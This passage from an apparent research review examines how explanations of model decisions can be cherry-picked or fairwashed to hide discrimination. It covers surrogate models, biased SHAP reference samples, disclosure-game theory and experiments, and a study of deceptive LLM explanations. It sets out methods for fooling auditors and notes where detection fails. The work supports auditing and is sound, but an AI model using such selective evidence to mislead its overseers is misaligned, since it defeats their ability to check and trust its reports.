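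To show how the choice of method affects an explanation, Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction of whether a person in Adult, a US census data set, earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave a large score to the person's age. DiCE, a counterfactual program that can also produce feature scores, ranked capital gains highest. Even if these methods don't really disagree because they measure different things, Bordt and colleagues point out that the provider decides which thing to measure, and the reader sees a bar chart of "important" features either way.

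A single method can also give different explanations depending on its settings. LIME's results depend on how many altered copies of the input it makes and how quickly their weight falls with distance from the original. SHAP comes in several versions, which can divide the credit between gender and title differently. Counterfactual programs need a definition of a "small" change, so someone has to decide how many euros of income count as much as one year of work. Researchers have worked out sensible defaults for some of these settings, but many reasonable options remain.

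A model's decision boundary separates the inputs it accepts from those it refuses. Two equally accurate models can have different boundaries. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on diabetes patients' data. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. For a typical applicant in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. Bob could defend either model by its accuracy, so an auditor would find it hard to object to his choice.

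A method such as SHAP compares the applicant with a set of records called the reference data. Suppose that Bob's model gives one point for every 1,000 euros of income and 30 extra points to men. Alice earns 40,000 euros, so she has 40 points. If half of all applicants are men and the average income is 50,000 euros, the average score is 65. Alice is 25 points below average, and SHAP attributes 15 of those points to gender and 10 to income. If Bob compares Alice only with other women, whose average income is 45,000 euros, she is 5 points below average. SHAP then attributes all 5 points to income and none to gender, because everyone in the comparison is a woman.

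Both calculations are correct. The second explains why Alice did worse than other women, which is a reasonable thing to ask, but it cannot reveal discrimination against women. Bordt and colleagues built a similar example with two groups, in which changing the reference data moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

### A definition of cherry-picking

If every provider has to choose, an auditor needs a way to separate ordinary choices from dishonest ones. Hinns and colleagues propose a definition for counterfactuals. It starts from the models and explanation methods that the provider considered, counting each random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) as a separate method. An explanation for an applicant $x$ is admissible if one of these methods produces it for one of these models.

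A utility function $u(x,e)$ scores each explanation $e$, for example by how few features it changes. The scores determine a ranking, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first:

$$\mathrm{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

Choosing among tied explanations is not cherry-picking, though Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the standard is too vague.

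The definition identifies departures from a good standard, but it does not identify a bad standard. If Bob's real standard were "the smallest change that doesn't mention gender", the explanation he sent could rank first under it. Hinns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the standard is sound and that the provider fixed it independently of the results. They leave it to each field to decide what counts as sound.

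### Five counterfactuals for one refusal

Hinns and colleagues illustrate the definition with a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros and has a temporary job. The model refuses her a loan, and five counterfactuals would each have changed the decision.

| | Income (€) | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
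| Application | 25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| 2 | 30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | 26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | 35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| 5 | 30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, it would send explanation 1, that the applicant would have got the loan if she had been a man with a slightly higher income. A lender who wanted to avoid mentioning gender could cherry-pick explanation 2 or 3 instead.

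Now suppose that the lender looks at the five explanations, sends number 3, and tells the auditor that his rule is to minimise distance. To calculate distance, Hinns and colleagues rescale income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the table, and count a change of gender or job type as 1. The distances for explanations 1 and 3 are

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.044, \qquad \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.025$$

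Explanation 3 ranks first by a small margin. Changing gender counts as exactly as large a change as switching to a permanent job, so the result depends on whether 3,000 euros is a bigger change than 1,000 euros plus one year of age.

An auditor who repeated this calculation would find that explanation 3 ranks first. She would also have trouble objecting to the rule, because distance is a standard measure and produces fewer ties than counting features does. Counting features gives explanations 2, 3 and 4 the same score. The lender deceives her only about when and why he chose the rule. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because he leaves out the standard he really used.

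A rule chosen afterwards has limits. Distance would not have helped a lender who had already sent explanation 2, because it ranks fourth by distance. The lender must also apply the same rule to other applicants, and a rule that suits the lender in one case may not in the next. An auditor who sees many cases therefore has a better chance of noticing that the rule was chosen afterwards than Alice, who sees only her own.

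### What an auditor could detect

Hinns and colleagues tested this with the Adult dataset, a random forest and DiCE. Their provider wanted explanations that never changed a person's sex, marital status or relationship (for example, husband or wife). They ran experiments for auditors with full and partial access, and argued from a proof for an auditor who sees only the explanations.

With full access, the auditor gets the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated rule. The provider ran DiCE with ten seeds, which gave up to ten candidates per person, and chose among them while avoiding the three features. When he said he had picked the closest candidate, ten cases were enough for the auditor to find that this was not always true. When he said he had picked the candidate with the fewest changes, she found no discrepancies in ten cases but eight in 100.

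Counting changes hides more because the counts are small whole numbers, so an explanation that leaves out sex often has the same count as one that includes it. If eight in 100 cases have a discrepancy, a random sample of ten would contain none about 43% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Even this auditor can check only the procedure that the provider declares. If the provider had tried 50 seeds and declared ten, the auditor could still reproduce the results and would not know about the other 40.

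An auditor with partial access lacks some of these details. If she doesn't know the seeds, for example, she cannot rebuild the list of candidates. She might instead look for a drop in quality, assuming that a provider who avoids certain features has to settle for worse explanations. Hinns and colleagues compared runs in which DiCE could change every feature with restricted runs in which it could change only the non-sensitive ones. They used 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the counterfactuals, giving 100 matched pairs, and averaged each run over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones.

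This is possible because the version of DiCE used in the experiments does not search for the best explanation. It changes one feature at random, then two, and so on, and stops as soon as the decision flips. Removing some features from the search can steer it away from pointless changes. In the other 75 pairs, the restricted explanations did not score better, so avoiding the sensitive features leaves some trace. But a real auditor sees only one set of explanations, with no unrestricted set to compare it to, and changing the random seed often made more difference than the restriction did. The experiments covered one data set, one type of model and one family of programs, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere.

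An auditor who sees only the explanations has the hardest task. Hinns and colleagues prove that she cannot determine whether an explanation is cherry-picked if there are no restrictions on the models, the methods or the utility function. Without such restrictions, any possible explanation is admissible, because some combination of model and method would produce it. To clear the provider, the auditor would have to show that no other explanation ranks higher, and no finite procedure can do this in general.

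The assumption is much stronger than anything an auditor would face in practice. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set of possible explanations is usually finite, though enormous. A single better-ranked explanation is enough to prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every possible explanation. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection at this level is logically possible but almost always infeasible.

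However, an auditor who knows that the model belongs to a simple class can sometimes detect a problem. If the explanations together imply a more complicated pattern than the class allows, something in the provider's account is wrong. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. This number is three for linear models with two features.

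In one example, a model accepts people of one gender only if they earn more than 50,000 euros, and people of the other gender only if they earn less. One refused applicant would be told that she should have earned more, and another that he should have earned less. In a linear model, a higher income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so if the two applicants compared their explanations, they would know that the model was not linear.

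Banks have often used linear scorecards, so the exception has some practical relevance, though Hinns and colleagues point out that this is a custom and not a legal requirement. The exception would not have helped Alice, because a linear model can reward income and years of work while also penalising women, and Bob's explanation is consistent with such a model.

### Simple models that look fairer than the original

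A provider can offer a surrogate, a model simple enough to read that imitates the original, instead of explaining individual decisions. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree. Even when fidelity is high, the remaining disagreements can be enough to hide discrimination.

Suppose Bob's model accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A surrogate that accepts 40 of each could agree with the model in 180 of the 200 cases, a fidelity of 90%, without showing the model's gap of 20 percentage points between men and women.

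Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that such surrogates exist for real data. They introduced the term fairwashing and searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated a random forest while treating two groups more equally. On the Adult data, the forest's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The best surrogate had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. Gender fell from second place to last in a ranking of the features by importance. On data about criminal defendants, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which might be low enough to make an auditor suspicious.

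They also produced surrogates for individual complaints, where the surrogate has to match the model's decision about one person and look fair among similar people. They considered 2,634 women in the Adult data who had received an unfavourable prediction, and for each one they found a surrogate that gave the same prediction and showed no gap.

High fidelity is not good evidence that a surrogate is honest, even when the fidelity holds for new people or other models. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) produced surrogates on four data sets that were less than half as unfair as the original models, by four measures of fairness. Their fidelities were above 81% on the hardest data set and above 96% on the easiest. The results were similar for people outside the group of complainants the surrogates were built to satisfy. Many surrogates also continued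 to work after the researchers replaced the original model with another. On the Adult data set, one surrogate that matched a neural network in 95% of cases matched three other models in 93% to 95%.

### Limits on detecting fairwashing

A surrogate that looks fairer than the model isn't proof of dishonesty either. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved that even honest surrogates understate the bias of an unfair model. Let $T$ be the share of the model's acceptances that the surrogate also accepts, and $F$ the share of its refusals that the surrogate mistakenly accepts. If the model accepts a proportion $p$ of some group, the surrogate accepts

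$$Tp + F(1-p) = F + (T-F)\,p$$

When $T$ and $F$ are the same for men and women, the apparent gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $T-F$. If $T$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.1, a gap of 20 points looks like 16, even though nobody tried to hide anything.

An honest surrogate makes similar mistakes about both groups, while a fairwashed one tends to make mistakes that favour the disadvantaged group or harm the other. Bob's surrogate, for example, could refuse ten men whom the model accepted and accept ten women whom the model refused. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector that compares the error rates of the two groups and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs the model's decisions about the complainants and access to the surrogate, but not to the model itself. With one combination of models on the COMPAS criminal justice data, halving the surrogate's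 gap roughly quadrupled the measured difference.

They also considered a provider who knows about the detector. With a threshold of 0.2, a provider whose model had a gap of 21.4 percentage points between racial groups could still produce a surrogate that had no gap and escaped detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that escaped detection had a gap of 10.7 points, so he could hide only half of the bias. A stricter threshold would limit him further, but the auditor would start to accuse honest providers, because honest surrogates also make somewhat different mistakes about different groups.

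An auditor who has the model's decisions and knows everyone's gender could skip the surrogate and calculate the gap herself. Bordt and colleagues argue more broadly that even checking whether an explanation matches a model requires querying the model, and that an examiner who can do that is better off testing it for discrimination directly.

This is good advice for measuring a gap, but a company may admit the gap and dispute its cause. If a job requires heavy lifting, for instance, a model that selects for strength will accept more men even if it ignores sex. The auditor then needs to know how much of the gap comes from sex itself, and feature attributions are one way to find out.

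### Choosing the reference data

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies an audit of this kind. The auditor knows the model's output for everyone in the company's data and has found a gap between two groups. She wants to use SHAP to divide the gap among the features, but for privacy reasons the company will not hand over all its records. It sends her a sample from each group, and she runs SHAP on the real model herself.

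The company can bias the result by choosing which people from the favoured group to include, without faking any records or changing the model. In 46 experiments with samples of 200 people, the score for the sensitive feature typically fell by about 90% on two data sets (COMPAS and a bank's marketing records) and by about 50% on two others (Adult and a data set on crime in American communities). In one example from Adult, gender had the most negative score before the manipulation and ranked sixth after it.

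The auditor checked each sample with two statistical tests, which compared the model's outputs for the people in the sample with its outputs for the whole group. The tests worked as intended on honest samples, with false alarms in at most 5% of cases, but they consistently missed the manipulation. They compared only outputs, and two people with the same output can differ in how much of it is due to gender. The company could therefore change the attribution while keeping the outputs representative.

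Laberge and colleagues mention several limits. Their main method hides one sensitive feature at a time and applies only to the common versions of SHAP that ignore correlations between features. Success also depended partly on luck, since the largest reductions on Adult and the crime data reached 90% but the typical one was about half. The company also has to control the sample, so this particular manipulation would not be possible if the auditor could draw the records at random herself.

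### Disagreement without dishonesty

Many of the same patterns appear when nobody intends to mislead. A lender who runs DiCE once, with whatever seed the software uses, may get an explanation about income when another seed would have given one about gender. Goethals and colleagues cite research indicating that most developers settle disagreements between explanations arbitrarily, for example by personal preference. They also distinguish deliberate manipulation from cases where a provider picks an unhelpful explanation because he doesn't know what the user needs. An auditor who finds that gender is missing from Alice's explanation therefore learns very little about Bob's intentions.

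A lender can even have good reasons to leave gender out. Alice wants to know what she can do to get a loan, and being told she would get one if she were a man would not help her. DiCE lets users specify which features an explanation may change, and a conscientious lender might exclude gender and age so that applicants get advice they can follow. But as Goethals and colleagues note, counterfactuals produced with that setting will never reveal discrimination by gender. Alice also wanted to know whether the decision was fair, and an explanation that gives good advice can be useless as evidence about fairness.

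Having many explanations can also be an advantage. Developers debugging a model learn more from several explanations than from one, and Goethals and colleagues mention work suggesting that loan applicants benefit from seeing more than one counterfactual. Bob's explanation was useful to the extent that Alice followed it and got her loan.

Goethals and colleagues also describe hypothetical abuses that don't involve hiding a biased model. A lender with a fair model could tell favoured applicants to ask for a slightly smaller loan and tell others to double their income. A recruiter could tell a candidate that knowing Python would have got him an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. Each explanation might be valid, and an auditor would notice the lender's pattern only by comparing the advice that different groups received.

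Some providers might select explanations for reasons many people would approve of, such as to avoid repeating a stereotype. Goethals and colleagues question whether an unregulated company should have the power to make that decision.

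## What can be learned from evidence that someone else selected

If the auditor knows that Bob picked the five files she is reading, she can take that into account. Economists have long studied how much someone in her position can still learn, and their earliest answer was that she can learn everything. They usually call the provider the sender and the overseer the receiver.

### Why a seller might disclose everything

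Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box. He can't lie on the label, but he can be vague or omit it. If a label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. For the same reason, she should assume that a box without a label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well state the true number. Economists call this result unravelling.

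Grossman chose a monopolist whom the customers will never meet again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading them. If unravelling works even with this seller, a law against lying is enough, and there is no need to force sellers to disclose what they know.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with $N$ pieces of data about his product. Let $e(x)$ be the quality a buyer would expect if she saw all the data $x$, and let $\hat e(x)$ be the quality she expects after hearing the salesman's report. The salesman could always show her everything, so he sends a different report only if it does at least as well:

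$$\hat e(x) \ge e(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

But a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves is right on average, so $\hat e$ and $e$ have the same average over all possible data. Both statements can be true only if $\hat e$ and $e$ are always equal, so the buyer learns everything that matters to her decision.

### What unravelling requires

Buyers must be able to check every statement without effort or expense. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's contributions to research on ulcers, which a patient might need years of medical training to understand.

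Buyers must also know how much the seller knows. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", so she notices if anything is missing. Unravelling can also fail if disclosure costs the seller money, or if buyers don't know which way he wants to influence them (Rappoport, 2025, *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*).

Finally, buyers have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found in a laboratory experiment that receivers were not suspicious enough, so senders did not always disclose what they had. Farina and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which businesses also withheld more than the theory predicts.

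### Showing K items out of N

Bob's auditor is also short of time. She can read only five of his 50 files, even if she is able to check any one of them, knows how many he holds and distrusts him completely.

Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the $N$ pieces of data. He found an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own, in which the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable pieces. The buyer assumes that the unreported pieces are no more favourable than the least favourable one she has seen. This assumption gives the salesman a reason to report all $k$ pieces, but the buyer still cannot know exactly what he left out.

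In the model that Farina and colleagues use, each item is also only a noisy sign of the truth. The sender knows the truth but cannot prove it, because even the best possible set of $K$ items could have come from the worst case. Unravelling requires a sender with good news to be able to prove it, so it fails here even though the receiver can check everything she sees and be as suspicious as she likes. A seller with 100 apples can prove that he has them, but a lender cannot prove with five files that its model is fair.

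Selection can also make misleading evidence much easier to find. Suppose Bob's model refuses only one in ten men with Alice's income. If the auditor drew five of their files at random, all five would be refusals about once in 100,000 tries. If Bob has 50 such files and chooses which five to show, he will be able to show five refusals more than half the time.

### The urn calculation

Farina and colleagues turn the model into a game with an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. In the yellow urn, 10% are marked A, 20% B, 25% C and 45% D. The sender sees the urn's colour, draws $N$ balls with replacement, and shows the receiver up to $K$ of them. The receiver then guesses the probability that the urn is red. The sender wants this guess to be as high as possible, whatever the true colour.

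Suppose that $K$ is 1 and that the sender shows an A whenever she has drawn one. The chance of drawing no A in $N$ tries is $0.55^N$ from the red urn and $0.90^N$ from the yellow one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the urn is red after the receiver sees an A is

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{A}) = \frac{1-0.55^N}{(1-0.55^N)+(1-0.90^N)}$$

The table gives the results for one A and, when the sender may show three balls, for three As.

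| Balls drawn (N) | Red urn gives at least one A | Yellow urn gives at least one A | Chance of red after one A (K = 1) | Red urn gives at least three As | Yellow urn gives at least three As | Chance of red after three As (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 83% | 27% | 0.75 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 0.60 | 90% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 0.50 | almost 100% | 89% | 0.53 |

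When the sender draws one ball, an A is strong evidence because the yellow urn rarely produces one. When she draws 50, almost every sender has an A to show, so the receiver's probability stays at about one half, even though the ball is still genuine and the receiver reasons just as well.

Farina and colleagues measure how informative the game is by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess. In equilibrium, when the sender can show one ball, this correlation rises from 0.48 at one draw to a peak of 0.59 at four, then falls to 0.45 at ten and 0.05 at 50. When the sender can show three balls, it rises from 0.70 at three draws to 0.85 at ten, then falls to 0.24 at 50.

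More draws can help the receiver because senders with a red urn become more likely to have strong evidence to show. With three draws, only 9% of them can show three As. With ten draws, 90% can, compared with only 7% of senders with a yellow urn. Weaker evidence also becomes more revealing. The chance of red is 0.56 if the sender draws one ball and shows a B, but below 0.01 if she draws ten and a B is the best she can show. As the number of draws keeps growing, however, senders with a yellow urn nearly always have enough As to imitate those with a red urn, and the correlation falls towards zero for any fixed $K$.

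This last result requires a top grade that both urns can produce. Farina and colleagues cite work on continuously varying evidence, where a better item is always possible and the correlation can keep rising with $N$ under some conditions. In their own model, increasing $K$ while $N$ stays the same never hurts a rational receiver, because the best three balls include the best one.

The game also has equilibria in which senders behave differently. In one, no sender shows any balls, because receivers would take any ball as a sign that the urn is yellow. Farina and colleagues prove that if receivers always respond better to better evidence, the only remaining outcome is the one in which senders show their best balls. Receivers in their experiment mostly responded this way. In 90% of comparisons between a better set of balls and a worse one, the better set led to a higher average guess.

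### How students played the game

In 2023, 414 students at Columbia University and New York University played 30 rounds for money. Each student was either a sender or a receiver throughout, and pairings were random and changed every round. The six treatments combined a $K$ of 1 or 3 with an $N$ of $K$, 10 or 50. Each student took part in only one treatment, and everyone in it knew both numbers. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers were more likely to win when it was more accurate. After each round, both players saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender had drawn. The analysis covers the last 15 rounds, when the players had some experience.

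When senders could show every ball they had drawn ($N = K$), many concealed bad ones. On average, they showed 66% of the balls they were allowed to show when $K$ was 1 and 63% when $K$ was 3. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed between 95% and 100%. Farina and colleagues graded each message, counting an A as 4 points and a D or a missing ball as 1. For senders who could show one ball, the average grade rose from 2.31 with one draw to 3.63 with ten. Across all treatments, 56% of senders chose the best available balls in at least 80% of the rounds.

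Farina and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the senders and called one group deception averse. When the urn was red, these senders showed their best balls like everyone else. When it was yellow, they avoided flattering balls and often showed their worst ones. They made up 9% of senders in the treatment with three balls out of ten and 17% in the one with three out of 50. In the second treatment, they earned an average of 51 points per round, compared with 65 for senders who played close to the equilibrium. Senders could not lie in this game, so these students gave up money to avoid misleading someone with true evidence.

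Because of them, the balls that senders showed carried more information than the theory predicts, especially when $N$ was large. This is encouraging but weak evidence about companies, because the students were playing for about $30 each and had no reputation or business to protect.

### Sceptical, but not sceptical enough

Receivers understood the basic problem, that an A is weaker evidence when the sender has more balls to choose from. When they saw an A in the one-ball game, they guessed 0.82 on average if the sender had drawn one ball and 0.64 if she had drawn 50.

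The first number matches the calculation, while the second is well above the theoretical 0.50. But 0.50 is correct only if every sender shows an A whenever possible. Some senders with a yellow urn didn't, so an A was better evidence than in the theory, and some of the receivers' trust was justified.

Farina and colleagues therefore compare each guess with the best reply to what senders actually did. For each message in each treatment, they calculate how often the urn was red when a sender sent it. If senders showed an A 200 times, for example, and the urn was red in 110 of those cases, the best guess after an A would be 0.55. With this benchmark, a receiver's guess doesn't count as a mistake if it correctly accounts for the senders' restraint.

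By this standard, guesses were still too high in all six treatments, by an average of 5 to 12 percentage points. When the number of draws rose from one to 50 in the one-ball game, receivers lowered their guesses by 17 points for equally good evidence, but should have lowered them by 26. When the number of draws rose from three to 50 in the three-ball game, they lowered their guesses by 28 points, but should have lowered them by 43.

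Receivers made mistakes about silence too. When $N$ equalled $K$ and the sender showed nothing, guesses were 10 to 15 points too high. When she showed as many balls as she was allowed, and so could not have selected, guesses were 5 points too high in the one-ball game and not significantly wrong in the three-ball game. Selected evidence led to errors of roughly the same size as silence, 5 to 12 points, but caused more error overall because it was far more common. In the one-ball game, receivers were shown nothing in about a third of the rounds when the sender drew one ball, and were shown selected evidence in nearly every round when she drew more. According to Farina and colleagues, a simple model can account for both mistakes by assuming that a fixed share of receivers take whatever they see at face value.

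The table shows how informative the game was in each treatment. The theoretical values are based on the balls that the students drew, so they differ slightly from the ones above. The last two columns are based on the same messages. The first of them uses the guesses of an ideal receiver who knows how the senders behaved, and the second uses the guesses of the real receivers.

| K | N | Theory | Ideal receiver | Real receivers |
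|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

In the three-ball game, senders conveyed more information with ten draws than with three, but real receivers gained almost nothing from the increase. With 50 draws, receivers missed more than half of the information available in the senders' messages.

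A second experiment, with more possible truths but only two kinds of evidence, led to similar conclusions. Both experiments were much simpler than a real audit. The students knew how much evidence existed, and after every round they saw what the sender had left out. An auditor rarely gets that kind of feedback, so she may find it harder to learn how sceptical to be.

### Why requiring K items helps little

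Mandatory disclosure, a common response to concealment, would force senders in this game to show exactly $K$ balls. When $N$ is large, this would change almost nothing, because senders already show 95% to 100% of their allowance. The rule also leaves the selection to the sender, so if Bob had to hand over five files, he could still choose the five refusals.

The rule could make a difference when $N$ equals $K$, but the benefit was small even then. Some deception-averse senders had withheld good balls when the urn was yellow, which was informative. Forcing them to show everything would have reduced the correlation for an ideal receiver from 0.46 to 0.44 in the one-ball game and from 0.73 to 0.69 in the three-ball game. Real receivers, however, find unselected evidence easier to interpret. When Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for one ball out of one, the correlation stayed at 0.32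 if receivers behaved as before and rose to 0.34 if their guesses became correct on average.

Banning selection directly is harder. To prove that Bob selected his files, an auditor would have to examine how he chose them or find a pattern across many disclosures. Farina and colleagues therefore consider indirect measures. One is to specify what the sender must disclose, as when a recruiter asks every candidate about the same parts of their work history. This reduces $N$. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) showed that limiting a sender's choice can make disclosures more informative. Reducing $N$ does not always help, though. In the three-ball game, cutting the draws from 50 to 10 would help an ideal receiver, but cutting them further to three would hurt her.

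Receivers can also require more evidence, such as two letters of recommendation instead of one. In theory this always helps, and it helped a great deal when senders had ten balls. When they had 50, requiring three balls instead of one made no significant difference, and the correlation for real receivers fell slightly. A sender who picks three balls out of 50 can still be very selective. If $K$ is small because the receiver has little time, asking for more may not be practical.

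The sender could instead summarize all the evidence. For example, Bob could report how many of the 50 men his model refused. But a summary leaves out detail, and someone has to check its accuracy, which may mean going through all the files. The receiver could also hear from a second sender who wants the opposite verdict, as in the oversight scheme called debate.

### When the reader does not know how much evidence exists

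Bob's auditor might not know whether he has 50 files or 5,000, and someone reading excerpts that an AI system chose from its own records may know even less about how many there are. Milgrom suggested treating $N$ as a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue the idea. Farina and colleagues analysed a simple case, with one item to show and only two kinds of evidence, and found that their main predictions still held.

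Unravelling can fail if the receiver doesn't know how much evidence exists, even when the sender is free to show everything. Rappoport describes a model that Dye introduced in 1985, in which a sender has either one piece of evidence or none. Suppose that a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the seller has a 50% chance of holding a test result that proves it. A seller with a bad result can pretend that he never ran the test. In equilibrium, he discloses only results above about 41, and buyers who see no result expect a quality of about 41. If buyers think there is a 90% chance that he has a result, both numbers fall to about 24. If they are certain that he has one, both fall to zero and the seller discloses everything, as in Grossman's example.

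Rappoport proved a general version of this for evidence of any complexity. Let $t$ and $t'$ be two collections of evidence such that a sender who has $t$ could pass for one who has $t'$ by leaving something out. A receiver with beliefs $f$ expects more evidence than one with beliefs $g$ if, for every such pair,

$$f(t)\,g(t') \ge f(t')\,g(t)$$

In other words, she thinks the fuller collection is relatively more likely. In the equilibrium that is best for receivers, she then responds no more favourably than the other receiver to any sender, whatever his evidence and her preferences. The converse holds if both receivers consider the same collections possible. The condition is stricter than expecting more items on average, because it has to hold for every pair.

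Rappoport connects this to the "CSI effect" in criminal trials, where jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence because they expect a prosecutor with a good case to have more. The result also means that a provider benefits if people believe he has little evidence. An auditor given the same five files by two lenders would be more suspicious of the one known for keeping detailed records than of the one known for losing files.

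*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies very large data sets, such as those that companies submit for drug approvals and mergers. In Gao's model, the sender can show as much data as he likes and drop any observations, and the receiver does not know how many he started with. Suppose a good drug helps 80% of patients and a mediocre one helps 40%. A company that tested the mediocre drug on 1,000 patients has 400 successes and 600 failures. If it drops 500 of the failures, it can report an 80% success rate among 500 patients, which looks exactly like an honest report on a good drug.

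The company had to give up half its data to do this. If the receiver knows that nobody could have tested more than 1,000 patients, then 600 patients with a success rate of 80% would prove that the drug is good, because a mediocre drug could not have produced 480 successes. A company with a good drug and only 300 patients cannot offer such proof, and the receiver, suspecting selection, thinks less of its drug even though the company reports everything. Gao found that, compared with full information, selection helps senders who have a lot of data and bad news, and harms those who have good news or little data. This kind of imitation becomes easier as the receiver becomes less certain about the size of the data set.

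This uncertainty can also hurt senders when they decide what research to do. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who publicly commits to one study and then may run others in private, publishing only the results he likes. Their main example is a drug company that registers its trials before approval but runs further ones afterwards. American law requires companies to report certain trials within a year, but only about 41% of 4,209 such trials met the deadline, according to research that Dai and colleagues cite.

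If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra studies the company could run, the company can prove that it is hiding nothing. It runs that many worthless studies and publishes them all, which leaves no capacity for a secret one. If the receiver doesn't know the maximum, this doesn't work, because the company could have run another study and hidden it.

Whether the regulator's uncertainty about the company's capacity to run secret studies hurts the company depends on what the public study shows. Suppose that she approves a drug for everyone if the probability that it works is at least two thirds, approves it for some patients if the probability is at least one third, and otherwise rejects it. If the public study puts the probability at one half, the company could secretly run a decisive study and publish it only if the result is good. She has reason to suspect this, so the public study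 alone may not convince her. If the public study puts the probability at three quarters, she already approves the drug for everyone, so the company gains nothing from another study. Dai and colleagues proved that, in settings like this one, if the company's best public study never leaves her at a probability where good news would still help, the company can always do as well as if it could promise to run no secret studies. Otherwise, it does strictly worse for some beliefs that she might hold about its capacity to run them.

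## How people respond to misleading AI explanations

The students in the urn experiment knew that the sender had picked the balls they saw and how many she could choose from. People who read an AI system's explanation usually don't know whether it was selected or how many alternatives there were. Researchers have tested how such readers respond when an explanation supports a wrong answer or leaves out a discriminatory rule. Some studies measure how much people trust the system, while others measure what they believe or what they would do. The results are hard to compare because someone can call an explanation trustworthy and still not act on it.

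### Leaving out race and adding detail

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) was the first paper to test adversarial explanations on expert readers. The researchers gave specialists in law and criminal justice misleading explanations of a model that the specialists could not inspect. These explanations made the specialists' trust in the model 9.8 times as high. Trust depended largely on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

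The experts' legal training rightly led them to check whether decisions about defendants depended on race, but such training does not help anyone find out whether an explanation lists every factor the model used. It may even make readers easier to satisfy, because a provider can predict which factors they will look for and leave those out of the explanation.

A provider can also mislead people by adding information. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll (2026) showed online participants a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Participants saw the model's decisions with different amounts of explanatory information, all of it accurate and most of it irrelevant to fairness. Those who saw more information agreed with the model more and were more likely to call it fair and unbiased.

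### Explanations for false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of simply being told something false. The 589 American participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback. The main analysis covers 11,780 ratings of news headlines.

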